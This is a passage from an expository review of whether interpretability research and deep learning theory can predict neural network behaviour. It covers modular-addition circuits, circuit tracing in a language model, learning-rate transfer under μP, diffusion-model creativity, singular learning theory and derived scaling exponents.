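The wrong answer 25 scores 0.998, because at this frequency eight steps come to almost exactly one full turn. A single frequency would leave the network with very little margin. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 17 gets a total of 5 and 25 gets about 1.4.

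Some of the evidence comes from measuring values inside the network. The identity for cos(*A* + *B*) combines two products whose coefficients are equal in size and opposite in sign. For frequency 14, the researchers measured coefficients of 44.6 and −43.6. Of the 512 units in the network's middle layer, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency.

The interventions are better evidence. When the researchers replaced the activity of those 433 units with the values from the formulas, the loss rose by only 3 per cent and the accuracy did not change. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the network's output raised the loss greatly, but deleting any other frequency did not. Keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70 per cent.

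In another test, they removed only the ten directions of activity that carried the five cosines and five sines to the output. The loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27. A program that treated all 113 answers as equally likely would have a loss of 4.73, so the network was doing worse than guessing. If it had been looking up stored answers, we would not expect so much to depend on these ten directions and so little on anything else.

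Nanda and colleagues also used the explanation to study how the network learned. They tracked the loss with only the five frequencies left in, and separately with those five taken out. The circuit formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while accuracy on new sums was still poor. Accuracy on them improved suddenly afterwards, as weight decay, which keeps shrinking the parameters during training, removed the memorised answers.

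This explains the jump, but Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have predicted when it would happen. Their measurements also require knowing the five frequencies, which they found by examining the trained network. So they could explain very well how the network works, and correctly predict the effects of interventions, without being able to forecast its training.

It also doesn't settle how other networks add. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that changing the training settings can produce a different mechanism for the same task. Multiplication seemed even harder to explain, because earlier researchers had found that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime used every frequency at once. But *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this finding came from listing the numbers in the wrong order.

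Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, and then they repeat. To multiply 6 by 5, we can add their places in this list, third and fifth, to get eighth. Because the list repeats every six entries, the eighth entry is the same as the second, which is 2. This is correct, since 6 × 5 = 30 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. Once the researchers put the numbers in an order like this one, they saw only a few frequencies, and the network turned out to be adding angles again. Reformulating the problem helped them find the mechanism, which shows that a network can look incomprehensible because researchers are describing it badly.

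### Tracing circuits in language models

Individual units in language models often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has units, and so spreads each concept over many of them. To separate the concepts again, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder, which describes the model's activity as a sum of a few features from a very long list. In a simple version, its loss is

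‖activity − Σ<sub>i</sub> *f*<sub>i</sub>**d**<sub>i</sub>‖² + λ Σ<sub>i</sub> |*f*<sub>i</sub>|

Here **d**<sub>i</sub> is the pattern of activity for feature *i*, and *f*<sub>i</sub> is how active the feature is. The first term penalises inaccurate descriptions and the second penalises descriptions that use many features. The number λ sets the balance between them.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a related method in *Circuit Tracing* to build a "replacement model", in which features replace many of the original model's units. For a small language model, the replacement's most likely next token (a word or part of one) matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts, which excluded easy ones. An outside replication, Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, reached 59 per cent token accuracy.

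To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model's errors and copy how the original model moves information between words, which makes the two models' outputs match exactly. They warn that the models may still use different mechanisms, so they treat the circuits they find as hypotheses and test them by intervening in the original model.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Asked to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It might have memorised this, or gone from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The researchers found features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for saying "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and turned on features for California, taken from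 a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain.

They also looked at how the model writes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began, and suppressing "rabbit" led the model to write a line ending in "habit". In a sample of 25 poems, activating the features for a chosen word made the line end in that word 70 per cent of the time. The researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme when it reached the end of the second line, which makes the finding more persuasive than one that matched their expectations.

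The most impressive case concerns addition. To add 36 and 59, the model roughly estimates the total and separately works out the last digit, using a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The same feature was active in an academic reference to volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960. That volume came out in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers swapped in the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the model changed the year to 1998, as their explanation of addition predicted.

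Other predictions failed. Features for unfamiliar names seemed to make the model decline to answer, but activating them did not make it decline a question about Michael Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues often had to push features far beyond their normal strength, which they take as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. The procedure also fixed certain internal effects, so some of the tests could not have failed. For this reason, the researchers put most weight on changes to the model's output.

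Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples come from these successes. Even in the successful cases, they had found only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The examples are good evidence that particular mechanisms exist, but little evidence of how well anyone understands the model on a randomly chosen prompt.

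A newer experiment shows how hard it is to know what a feature does. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, compared two features that both seemed to mean "green" when a model named the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the other did nothing. The second feature was connected to features for writing colours as computer codes, so the researchers expected it to matter when someone asked for the code for green. Suppressing it then changed the answer to the code for blue.

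They then collected ten groups of similar-looking features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to change a given answer. A score of 0 means always ranking the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at examples of text that activate it. With only those examples, Claude scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding information about the features' connections improved the score to 0.381, and the best combination of information gave 0.355. The experiment was small and informal.

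### Judging an explanation by more than its predictions

Ayonrinde and Jaburi want people to judge explanations of networks by several virtues. They count an explanation as more "accurate" the more probable it makes data that researchers already had (accommodation), and as more "fruitful" the more probable it makes data they had not yet seen (prediction). They consider fruitfulness one of the three most important virtues, along with simplicity and being hard to vary.

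An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit to it would increase

log(accuracy) − complexity

Judging an explanation by its fit and its number of parts resembles Akaike's score, which rewards a statistical model for fitting the data and penalises it for each extra parameter. Sparse autoencoders have a problem by this standard because some of their features have little effect on the model's outputs, so researchers can alter those features without worsening the explanation's fit. Researchers can also keep adding features without a clear reason.

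Another virtue is co-explanation, which means accounting together for facts that would otherwise be separate. Suppose an explanation gives each of two facts a probability of a half but implies that they are either both true or both false. The chance that both are true is then a half, rather than the quarter it would be if they were independent, and the difference counts in the explanation's favour. Explaining addition by a feature that also works out the dates of journals has this virtue. Ayonrinde and Jaburi complain that research on circuits usually lacks it, because people study one circuit at a time and seldom look for general laws about which circuits networks will contain. They compare this to naming every beetle in a forest without learning how beetles evolved.

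The list is useful because it shows how an explanation can predict well and still be poor. But it doesn't specify how much accuracy to give up for simplicity, so people could agree on every virtue and still choose different explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that nobody has settled how to measure simplicity for networks. They see promise in converting explanations into mathematical proofs about a network's performance, which would at least provide definite measures of accuracy and simplicity.

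### Whether full understanding should be the goal

In March 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. The team had tested detectors for harmful chatbot requests, including requests disguised in ways not found in the training data. A simple detector using the model's raw activity was nearly perfect. Detectors using a small number of sparse autoencoder features did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar requests, where people had hoped meaningful features would help most. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

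Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott went further two months later in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that years of effort had produced little insight, and that complex systems can rarely be explained by building up from their small parts. A model that takes up terabytes may have no accurate description short enough for a person to understand. They recommended working from the top down, by studying and controlling patterns spread over the whole network.

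Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if people can understand the algorithms in networks that generalise. The modular addition network supports this, but it has one layer and one task, so it is weak evidence about a chatbot. Hendrycks and Hiscott's complaint about a lack of insight is too sweeping, though. Anthropic had already published the experiment with Texas and California, and people learned something specific from it that they could not have read from the model's answer. Working from the top down also relies on interventions. Someone who amplifies a pattern spread over thousands of units and predicts the result is also meeting Woodward's demand, using a larger part.

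By December 2025, the DeepMind team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to trying to solve particular problems in making advanced AI safe, and testing its progress by experiment. Neel Nanda and seven colleagues described the change that month in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Under this approach, a crude method is better than a detailed explanation if only the method helps solve the problem.

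Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the original goal a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compared the choice to debugging, where finding out why a program fails lets a programmer fix the cause. If the programmer just tries changes until the symptom goes away, the bug may come back in another form. Gao also argued that researchers can measure progress towards the ambitious goal by finding how small a circuit can still do a task when they ablate everything else. Gao and others at OpenAI had trained language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, and found circuits for simple tasks that were about 16 times smaller than in comparable ordinary models. Such models are much less efficient to train and run, so the work does not yet explain the models that people use.

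Recent work on ordinary models gives the ambitious side more evidence. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) question whether single units, or neurons, mix unrelated concepts as much as researchers had thought. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to say "John". Judging neurons by what they contribute to the output, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active. That would make the parts much easier to identify, although researchers would still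 have to work out what millions of them do together.

Anthropic's team has nevertheless moved in the same direction as DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly at fully understanding networks' mechanisms but now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who only read what a model writes may miss more. Another is that models have misbehaved in real incidents, and investigators want to know what was happening inside them at the time. The team is also developing ways to identify the concepts a model is representing without tracing a whole circuit. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version of one such method that more reliably finds the intermediate steps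 in a model's reasoning.

A partial explanation can be enough to investigate why a model misbehaves. If suppressing one feature stops the misbehaviour, the investigators have learned something about the cause even if they know nothing about most of the network. Showing that a model contains nothing dangerous is much harder, because the danger may lie in a part that nobody has examined. Lindsey and colleagues conceded in 2025 that if their methods found no problem in a model, this would be only very modest evidence that it was safe.

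## Does theory predict what training will produce?

Interpretability researchers mostly start work after training has ended. Some theorists want to predict what training will produce before it starts, which is a harder way to meet the predictive standard. Unlike people who study nature, they know the equations from the start because, as Nguyen points out, mathematics and code completely specify a network and its training. But the equations can involve trillions of parameters, and real data rarely fit neat assumptions. Theorists therefore simplify the problem until they can solve the equations, then check whether the solution also holds for ordinary networks.

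### The order in which a linear network learns

One way to simplify a network is to remove the step that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each layer of the resulting linear network only multiplies and adds, so a single layer could compute the same output. Training is still complicated because the parameters in different layers multiply one another. The two-parameter network in the first section behaves like a linear network when *a* and the input are positive, because its output is then *a* × *b* × *x*.

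Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how such networks learn. They divide the training data into independent patterns that connect inputs to outputs, each with a strength *s*. In data about living things, a strong pattern might separate plants from animals and a weaker one might separate birds from fish. If *u* is how much of a pattern the network has learned so far, then

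d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*) / τ

where τ depends on the size of the training steps. Learning starts slowly because *u* is small, speeds up, and slows again as *u* approaches *s*. Starting from *u*<sub>0</sub>, the network has learned half the pattern after a time of

*t* = (τ / 2*s*) × ln((*s* − *u*<sub>0</sub>) / *u*<sub>0</sub>)

Suppose *u*<sub>0</sub> is 0.001 and the data contain patterns of strength 3 and 1. The network will half-learn the stronger pattern after 1.33τ and the weaker one after 3.45τ. At 1.33τ, it will have learned only 1.4 per cent of the weaker pattern. The loss should therefore stay level for a while, drop quickly, level off and drop again.

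The derivation assumes very small training steps, inputs that are uncorrelated with one another, and small starting weights arranged so that the patterns don't interfere. Saxe and colleagues tested it without that arrangement, training linear networks from small random weights on 32 made-up items related by a family tree, each with 1,000 features. The formula approximated the results reasonably well. It also roughly fitted a nonlinear network on the same task, though they warned that this probably depended on the task. Simon and colleagues report that later researchers have often seen nonlinear networks learn simpler functions before more complex ones. The predicted order of learning therefore seems to hold more widely than the predicted timing.

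Saxe and colleagues used the same mathematics to discover that, with certain starting weights, adding layers delays learning by only a limited amount, however many layers there are. Random weights have this property if they preserve the length of the signals passing through them, but the usual random weights don't.

### Networks of infinite width

Another simplification is to imagine that each layer has infinitely many units. In a layer with *N* units, the network adds up their weighted contributions and divides by √*N* to keep the total a reasonable size. To raise the output by 1, training needs to shift each weight by only about 1/√*N*, because *N* shifts of that size, divided by √*N*, make 1. That is about 0.01 with 10,000 units and 0.0001 with 100 million. As *N* approaches infinity, the weights hardly move, which is why the tangent kernel keeps its starting value.

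Because theorists know this kernel in advance, they can also estimate the error on new inputs. In *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2023), Simon and three colleagues gave a compact formula for this. The kernel divides the functions that the network might have to learn into patterns, and it gives pattern *i* a strength λ<sub>i</sub>. For *n* training examples, we first find the number κ that satisfies

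Σ<sub>i</sub> λ<sub>i</sub> / (λ<sub>i</sub> + κ) = *n*

The fraction of pattern *i* that the network learns is then *L*<sub>i</sub> = λ<sub>i</sub> / (λ<sub>i</sub> + κ). If the function to be learned consists only of pattern *i*, with no noise, the average squared error on new inputs is about

(1 − *L*<sub>i</sub>)² × *n* / (*n* − Σ<sub>j</sub> *L*<sub>j</sub>²)

where always answering zero would give an error of 1.

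Suppose there are 20 training examples, and the kernel has 10 patterns of strength 9 and 22 of strength 1. Then κ is 1, since 10 × 0.9 + 22 × 0.5 = 20. The second factor in the formula is 20 / (20 − 8.1 − 5.5), or about 3.1. The predicted error is 0.03 for a strong pattern and 0.78 for a weak one. This example is too small for the approximation to be very accurate, but it shows how to predict, before training, which functions a network will learn from a given amount of data. The theory assumes squared error and small steps. Simon and colleagues report that its predictions closely match experiments on networks that stay near the limit.

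Most useful networks do not stay near their initial weights. If the weights hardly move, the hidden units' responses hardly change either, so the network cannot learn new features. The theory therefore tends to overestimate how much data real networks need. The frozen kernel in the section on reformulation went wrong for the same reason.

The scale of a network's output, as well as its width, affects how it trains. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate a network with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its units' weights grew and lined up with the three units it was imitating. When they multiplied the output by 30, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell. Theorists call the first kind of training "rich" and the second "lazy".

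Training stays rich in a different infinite limit, where the network divides the total by *N* rather than √*N*. Each weight then has to move by about 1 to raise the output by 1, however many units there are. Theorists have no general formula for the test error of such networks. They have solved special cases, such as when the correct output depends on only a few directions in the input, and have proved that rich networks then need fewer examples than kernel methods. The lazy theory may still be useful for fine-tuning, where engineers briefly retrain a language model for a particular purpose, because there is some evidence that the weights move little enough for the theory to apply.

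### Carrying a learning rate from a small model to a large one

The rich limit led to one of the most useful predictions in deep learning theory, which is about the learning rate. The learning rate is the size of the steps in gradient descent. Training breaks down if it is too high and is needlessly slow if it is too low. Engineers usually find a good value by trying several, which is too expensive when each training run costs millions of dollars. They would like to find it on a small model, but the best value often changes with model size.

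*Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) explains the change with a simple linear network. The network multiplies its input by each of *N* weights *u*<sub>i</sub>, multiplies each result by another weight *v*<sub>i</sub>, and adds up the products. One training step changes each *v*<sub>i</sub> by θ*u*<sub>i</sub>, where θ depends on the error. For an input of 1, this alone changes the output by θ × Σ<sub>i</sub> *u*<sub>i</sub>², which is about θ*N* if the *u*<sub>i</sub> have a typical size of 1. The same step therefore has 64 times the effect on a network 64 times as wide. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues use the maximal update parametrization (μP), a set of rules that scales each layer so that a step has about the same effect at any width.

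Suppose an engineer finds that a learning rate of 0.0064 works best for a network of width 128, using Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent. The full-sized network has a width of 8,192, which is 64 times as wide. Under μP, the engineer would use these settings:

- For the input weights and the constants that each unit adds, the learning rate stays at 0.0064.
- For the hidden and output weights, it becomes 0.0064 / 64 = 0.0001.
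- The random starting values of the output weights are typically an eighth of their usual size at that width, because their variance has to be 64 times smaller.

Without these rules, the best learning rate for an image classifier changed by roughly a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192, and using the smallest network's best rate on the largest gave very bad results. With the rules, the best rate hardly changed. Yang and colleagues also tuned a language model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The large model did better than the published results for a version of GPT-3 the same size, and the tuning took 7 per cent as much compute as the training.

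The theory covers changes in width. Yang and colleagues had only experimental evidence that settings also transfer between models that differ in number of layers or length of training. They did not expect a setting tuned on one kind of data to be right for another. They also listed settings that do not transfer, including the strength of weight decay, which gradually shrinks the parameters.

Weight decay matters a great deal for transferring learning rates between networks of different widths. The μP rules assume that updates to a layer line up with its inputs much better than its existing weights do, by a factor proportional to the square root of the width. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured this factor while training language models and found that it soon fell to about 1 at every width. From then on, wide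 and narrow networks needed updates of the same size relative to their weights, but μP gives a network 16 times as wide relative updates only a quarter of the size.

So why does the learning rate transfer? After a while, the relative size of the updates settles at a value proportional to

√(learning rate × weight decay)

If engineers divide the learning rate by 16 and leave weight decay alone, the relative updates shrink to a quarter, as μP prescribes. If they also multiply weight decay by 16, the updates don't shrink. In experiments with models of up to about a billion parameters, Kosson and colleagues found that the second method transferred well and the first badly. They think μP mainly helps by making the first steps of training gentler, and they could mostly replace it with a longer warm-up, during which the learning rate rises gradually.

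The prediction that one learning rate would suit many widths was right, even though its stated reason applied to only a small part of training. This counts against treating a correct prediction as proof that people understand why it came true. Someone who relied on the derivation to set weight decay would have chosen the first method, because it keeps the relative updates at the size the theory calls for, and the learning rate would then have transferred badly.

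### Predicting individual images

Most predictions about training concern averages, but Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, tried to predict individual images. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. It learns to do this by removing noise that has been added to its training images. A model that learned this task perfectly would always end up at one of its training images, so diffusion models produce new images only because they learn it imperfectly.

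Kamb and Ganguli attribute the failure to two features of convolutional networks. Each part of the output depends mainly on nearby pixels, and the network treats all parts of an image in the same way. They calculated the best possible noise remover with these two limitations. For each pixel, it compares the surrounding patch with every patch in the training images and gives training patch *p* a weight proportional to

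exp(−*D*<sub>p</sub>² / 2σ²)

Here *D*<sub>p</sub> is the difference between the two patches and σ² is the amount of noise. The pixel then moves towards the weighted average of the training patches' central pixels. As the noise decreases, the closest match gets nearly all the weight. Different parts of the picture can match patches from different training images, so the result is a mosaic. If the training set contains only a black square and a white square, and the patches are three pixels wide, the method can produce a huge number of patterns in which each pixel has the majority colour of its patch.

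To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the same noise to their formula and to trained networks, and compared the resulting pictures. They used two network designs, ResNet and U-Net, and four sets of small images. An *r*² of 1 means the pixels of the two pictures match except for a change in brightness and contrast, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table gives the median *r*² for 100 pictures, along with the *r*² from predicting that the network will reproduce a training image.

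| Training images | Network | Kamb and Ganguli's theory | Reproducing a training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | U-Net | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | U-Net | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR10) | ResNet | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR10) | U-Net | 0.90 | 0.41 |
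| Faces (CelebA) | ResNet | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| Faces (CelebA) | U-Net | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR10) | U-Net with attention | 0.77 | 0.48 |

The theory even predicts some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the last stages, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so each part of the picture can become a leg regardless of how many legs there already are.

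However, Kamb and Ganguli could not make these predictions before training. They say they have no way to predict the right patch size, which changes as the noise decreases, so they had to find it by comparing their formula with the trained network. This gave them one number to adjust for each of 20 steps. A colour image contains 3,072 numbers, so the adjustment can't account for most of the agreement. They also had to choose a version of the theory. For the U-Net trained on faces, the best match came from a version in which a patch can copy training patches only from the same position.

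The last row of the table is a stricter test. Attention lets a network combine information from distant parts of an image, which the theory rules out. Kamb and Ganguli reused the patch sizes from another network, so they adjusted nothing to fit this one. The predictions were clearly worse but still much better than the alternative. The network often seemed to turn part of the predicted mosaic into a recognisable object, and the theory does not explain how.

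Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, disagree about the cause. They argue that networks rely on nearby pixels because nearby pixels are correlated in ordinary photographs, not because the networks are convolutional. The best purely linear noise remover, which has no convolutional design, also relies mostly on nearby pixels. On specialised sets of images, the pixels that matter form very different patterns. Lukoianov and colleagues used the correlations to build a formula that matched a trained network better than earlier formulas did. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* also reports successfully imitating networks by combining noise removers that each use part of an image.

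Simon and colleagues describe another finding that supports Lukoianov's view. Diffusion models with quite different designs, including transformers, can produce nearly identical images from the same noise, which would be surprising if convolution were responsible. If the data determine which pixels matter, theorists may be able to calculate the patch sizes without a trained network. That would remove the main weakness in Kamb and Ganguli's predictions.

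### Measures that were supposed to predict generalisation

Theorists have had much less success with the older question of which networks will generalise. Networks flexible enough to fit shuffled labels can still generalise when trained on the correct ones, so flexibility alone does not predict overfitting. Many researchers therefore looked for another measure that would predict generalisation, such as the overall size of the weights or sharpness, which is how quickly the loss rises when the weights change slightly.

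Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues compared more than 40 of these measures in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They trained over 10,000 image classifiers while systematically varying settings such as the learning rate and the number of layers, then checked whether each measure ranked the networks correctly. Several measures based on the size of the weights did badly even though theorists had derived them from proofs, and some tended to rank the networks backwards. Measures related to sharpness did best.

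These were averages over many comparisons, which can hide failures. In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues tested how each measure did in its worst set of conditions, and none was better than a coin toss. The measures that had looked promising seemed to reflect some changes to training but not others. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharpness in modern networks was more closely related to settings such as the learning rate than to performance on new inputs.

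A more successful method compares networks' outputs instead of examining their weights. If we train two copies of a network on the same examples but with different random choices, they will disagree about some new inputs. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues found in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) that the rate of disagreement was close to the rate of error, so we can estimate the error without knowing any of the correct answers. They proved that this works if the copies are collectively well calibrated, meaning that when 80 per cent of them choose an answer, it is right 80 per cent of the time. The method predicts the error rate on unseen inputs, but it requires training the network twice and does little to explain why the network generalises.

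### The argument over singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, offers a different measure with a stronger mathematical basis. In simple statistical models, each setting of the parameters gives different predictions. Networks are "singular" because many settings can give the same predictions. In the two-parameter network, for example, any positive *a* and *b* with a product of 2 will double the input.

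Watanabe's theory concerns an ideal Bayesian learner, which considers all possible parameters and weighs them by how well they fit the data. For *n* examples, the learner prefers the region of parameters with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

*F* = *nL* + λ ln *n*

Here *L* is the lowest average loss in the region and λ is the region's learning coefficient, which measures how quickly the set of acceptable parameters shrinks as we require the loss to be closer to the minimum. If the loss has to be within ε of the minimum, the volume of this set is roughly proportional to ε<sup>λ</sup>. In an ordinary model with two parameters, the acceptable parameters form a disc around the best point, with an area proportional to ε, so λ is 1. In the two-parameter network, they form a strip along the curve *a* × *b* = 2, with a width proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2. By this measure, the network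 is as complex as an ordinary model with one parameter.

The formula predicts sudden changes. Suppose one region has a loss of 0.31 and a λ of 5, and another has a loss of 0.30 and a λ of 50. The learner will settle in the first, simpler region until there are about 49,000 examples, then switch to the second. Watanabe also proved that, for large *n*, the extra loss on new data is about λ/*n*, so a network with a low λ should generalise well.

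Some of the theory's supporters took this as an explanation of why neural networks generalise. Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023). Skalse's main point was that a bias towards functions with a low λ helps only if those functions are correct in the real world. An architecture might have a vast number of ways to encode a useless lookup table but only one way to encode the right rule. If both fit the training data, the formula implies that the learner will be biased towards the table. To explain why real networks generalise, we would have to know why their architectures give useful functions a low λ. The formula doesn't explain this, because it takes the architecture as given.

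Skalse's objection is a good one against the claim that the theory has already explained generalisation. Supporters can reply that the formula at least identifies the quantity that needs explaining, and that theorists can now investigate which functions have a low λ. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, addressed this problem in *Simple versus Short* (2024), which connects a low λ with programs that still work when their code contains errors. The result would answer Skalse only if something similar is true of real architectures and tasks.

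Another gap is that engineers train networks with gradient descent, which is not a Bayesian learner, so researchers have tested whether λ is informative about networks trained this way. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for estimating λ, and the estimates agreed with the known values for linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues tracked the estimate while training a small language model (*The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, 2024). Changes in its trend divided training into stages. The model first learned about pairs of words, then about longer phrases, and later learned to continue patterns from earlier in the text. This suggests that λ measures something real, but the researchers identified the stages after training, so they did not predict their timing.

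### Objections to looking for a theory at all

Simon and colleagues expect these scattered results to grow into a general theory. Skeptics object that capable people have tried for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that successful deep learning is fairly recent, that theorists can now test their ideas quickly by experiment, and that other sciences also took decades to develop. Skeptics also say that the networks theorists understand are far too simple to teach us about large language models. Simon and colleagues accept that a theory of the whole model is a long way off, but point out that partial theories already help people train large models. Learning-rate transfer is one example, though the work on weight decay shows that a partial theory can help engineers before anyone knows exactly why it works.

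Simon and colleagues add psychology to their comparison with physics and biology, and expect research at all three levels to be necessary, though some people think only a model's high-level behaviour matters.

Others expect AI systems to work out a theory before people do. Simon and colleagues think that human experts will stay involved, and that people will need a theory they can follow if they want to oversee AI. The second point is stronger, because the first is only a forecast. Nguyen notes that language models can already solve research-level problems in mathematics.

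The objection best supported by experiments is that we need a theory of data rather than of networks. Simon and colleagues think we need both. Lukoianov's results suggest that an important part of what diffusion models do comes from the statistics of photographs, and the same may be true of language models and text.

### Deriving a scaling exponent from text

As engineers give language models more training data, the loss falls along a regular curve. Engineers can measure the curve's steepness, called the exponent, by training several models. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponent across realistic settings, and they regard predicting it as a decisive test for any explanation of the curves.

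Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, have made the best attempt so far. Their argument starts from how far back in a text a model can usefully look. Words that are close together affect each other more than words that are far apart. If *d* is the distance in tokens, the strength of the correlation falls roughly as

*d*<sup>−β</sup>

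In a training set of *P* tokens, chance produces false correlations of about 1/√*P*. A model can detect a real correlation only if it is stronger than this, so the greatest useful distance is about

*d*\* = *P*<sup>1/(2β)</sup>

Seeing more of the preceding text also makes the next token easier to predict. The remaining avoidable uncertainty falls roughly as *d*<sup>−γ</sup>. Putting *d*\* into this expression shows how the avoidable part of the loss depends on the amount of data:

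avoidable loss ∝ *P*<sup>−γ/(2β)</sup>

Cagnetta and colleagues measured β and γ for two collections of text. For TinyStories, a set of short stories written by language models, β is 0.88 and γ is 0.325, so the predicted exponent is 0.325 / 1.76, or 0.185. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, β is 0.94 and γ is 0.265, which gives 0.141. With these exponents, ten times as much data should remove about 35 per cent of the avoidable loss on TinyStories and about 28 per cent on WikiText.

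They then trained language models on different amounts of each text. The measured exponents were consistent with the predictions for all eight WikiText points they used, and for up to 10 of the first 12 on TinyStories. The theory also implies that the learning curves for different distances should coincide after rescaling by β and γ, and they approximately did. This is a harder test than matching one slope, because the same two numbers have to fit all the curves.

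Nguyen complains that predictions in deep learning usually hold only in closely related settings, whereas the gravity we feel on Earth also keeps the Moon in orbit. The formula for scaling exponents does better than most by this standard, since it correctly predicts a different exponent for each of two very different kinds of text.

This isn't a prediction made entirely before training, though. Researchers can measure β by counting tokens, but there are too many possible passages to measure γ in the same way. Cagnetta and colleagues instead estimated γ from how the loss of the best-trained model varied with distance, then used it to predict how the overall loss would vary with the amount of data. The argument isn't circular, because these are separate measurements and several kinds of model gave similar values of γ. But predicting the exponent for a new kind of text would still require training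 at least one good model on it first.

The derivation also assumes that a model quickly learns to use everything within the useful distance. Cagnetta and colleagues found evidence for this in their own models, but they expect it to be false for kernel methods and for networks with few layers. In their experiments, the useful distance reached only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. On WikiText, the correlations follow a different curve beyond about 32 tokens, so the exponent might be different for a larger training set. The largest language models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at once, and Cagnetta and colleagues do not know whether the formula still works at that scale.

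## Do accounts of a network's inner workings predict what it does on new inputs?

A formula for the loss describes a network's average performance. People who rely on the network also want to know how it will respond to kinds of input absent from its training data, and they might hope to find out by looking inside it. But interpretability researchers usually test their accounts of a network by intervening on it, and less often use those accounts to predict its answers to unfamiliar inputs.

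In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small networks on tasks that two rules could solve. They examined the networks only on familiar inputs, then predicted which rule each one would follow when the rules disagreed.

### Two rules for the same brackets

In the main task, a network takes a string of up to 40 round brackets and outputs yes or no. One possible rule is to output yes if the string has as many closing brackets as opening ones. A stricter rule also requires proper nesting, which means the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point when reading from the left.

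| String | Equal numbers? | Properly nested? | Kind of string in the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the answer "yes" |
|)) | No | No | Yes, with the answer "no" |
|)( | Yes | No | No |

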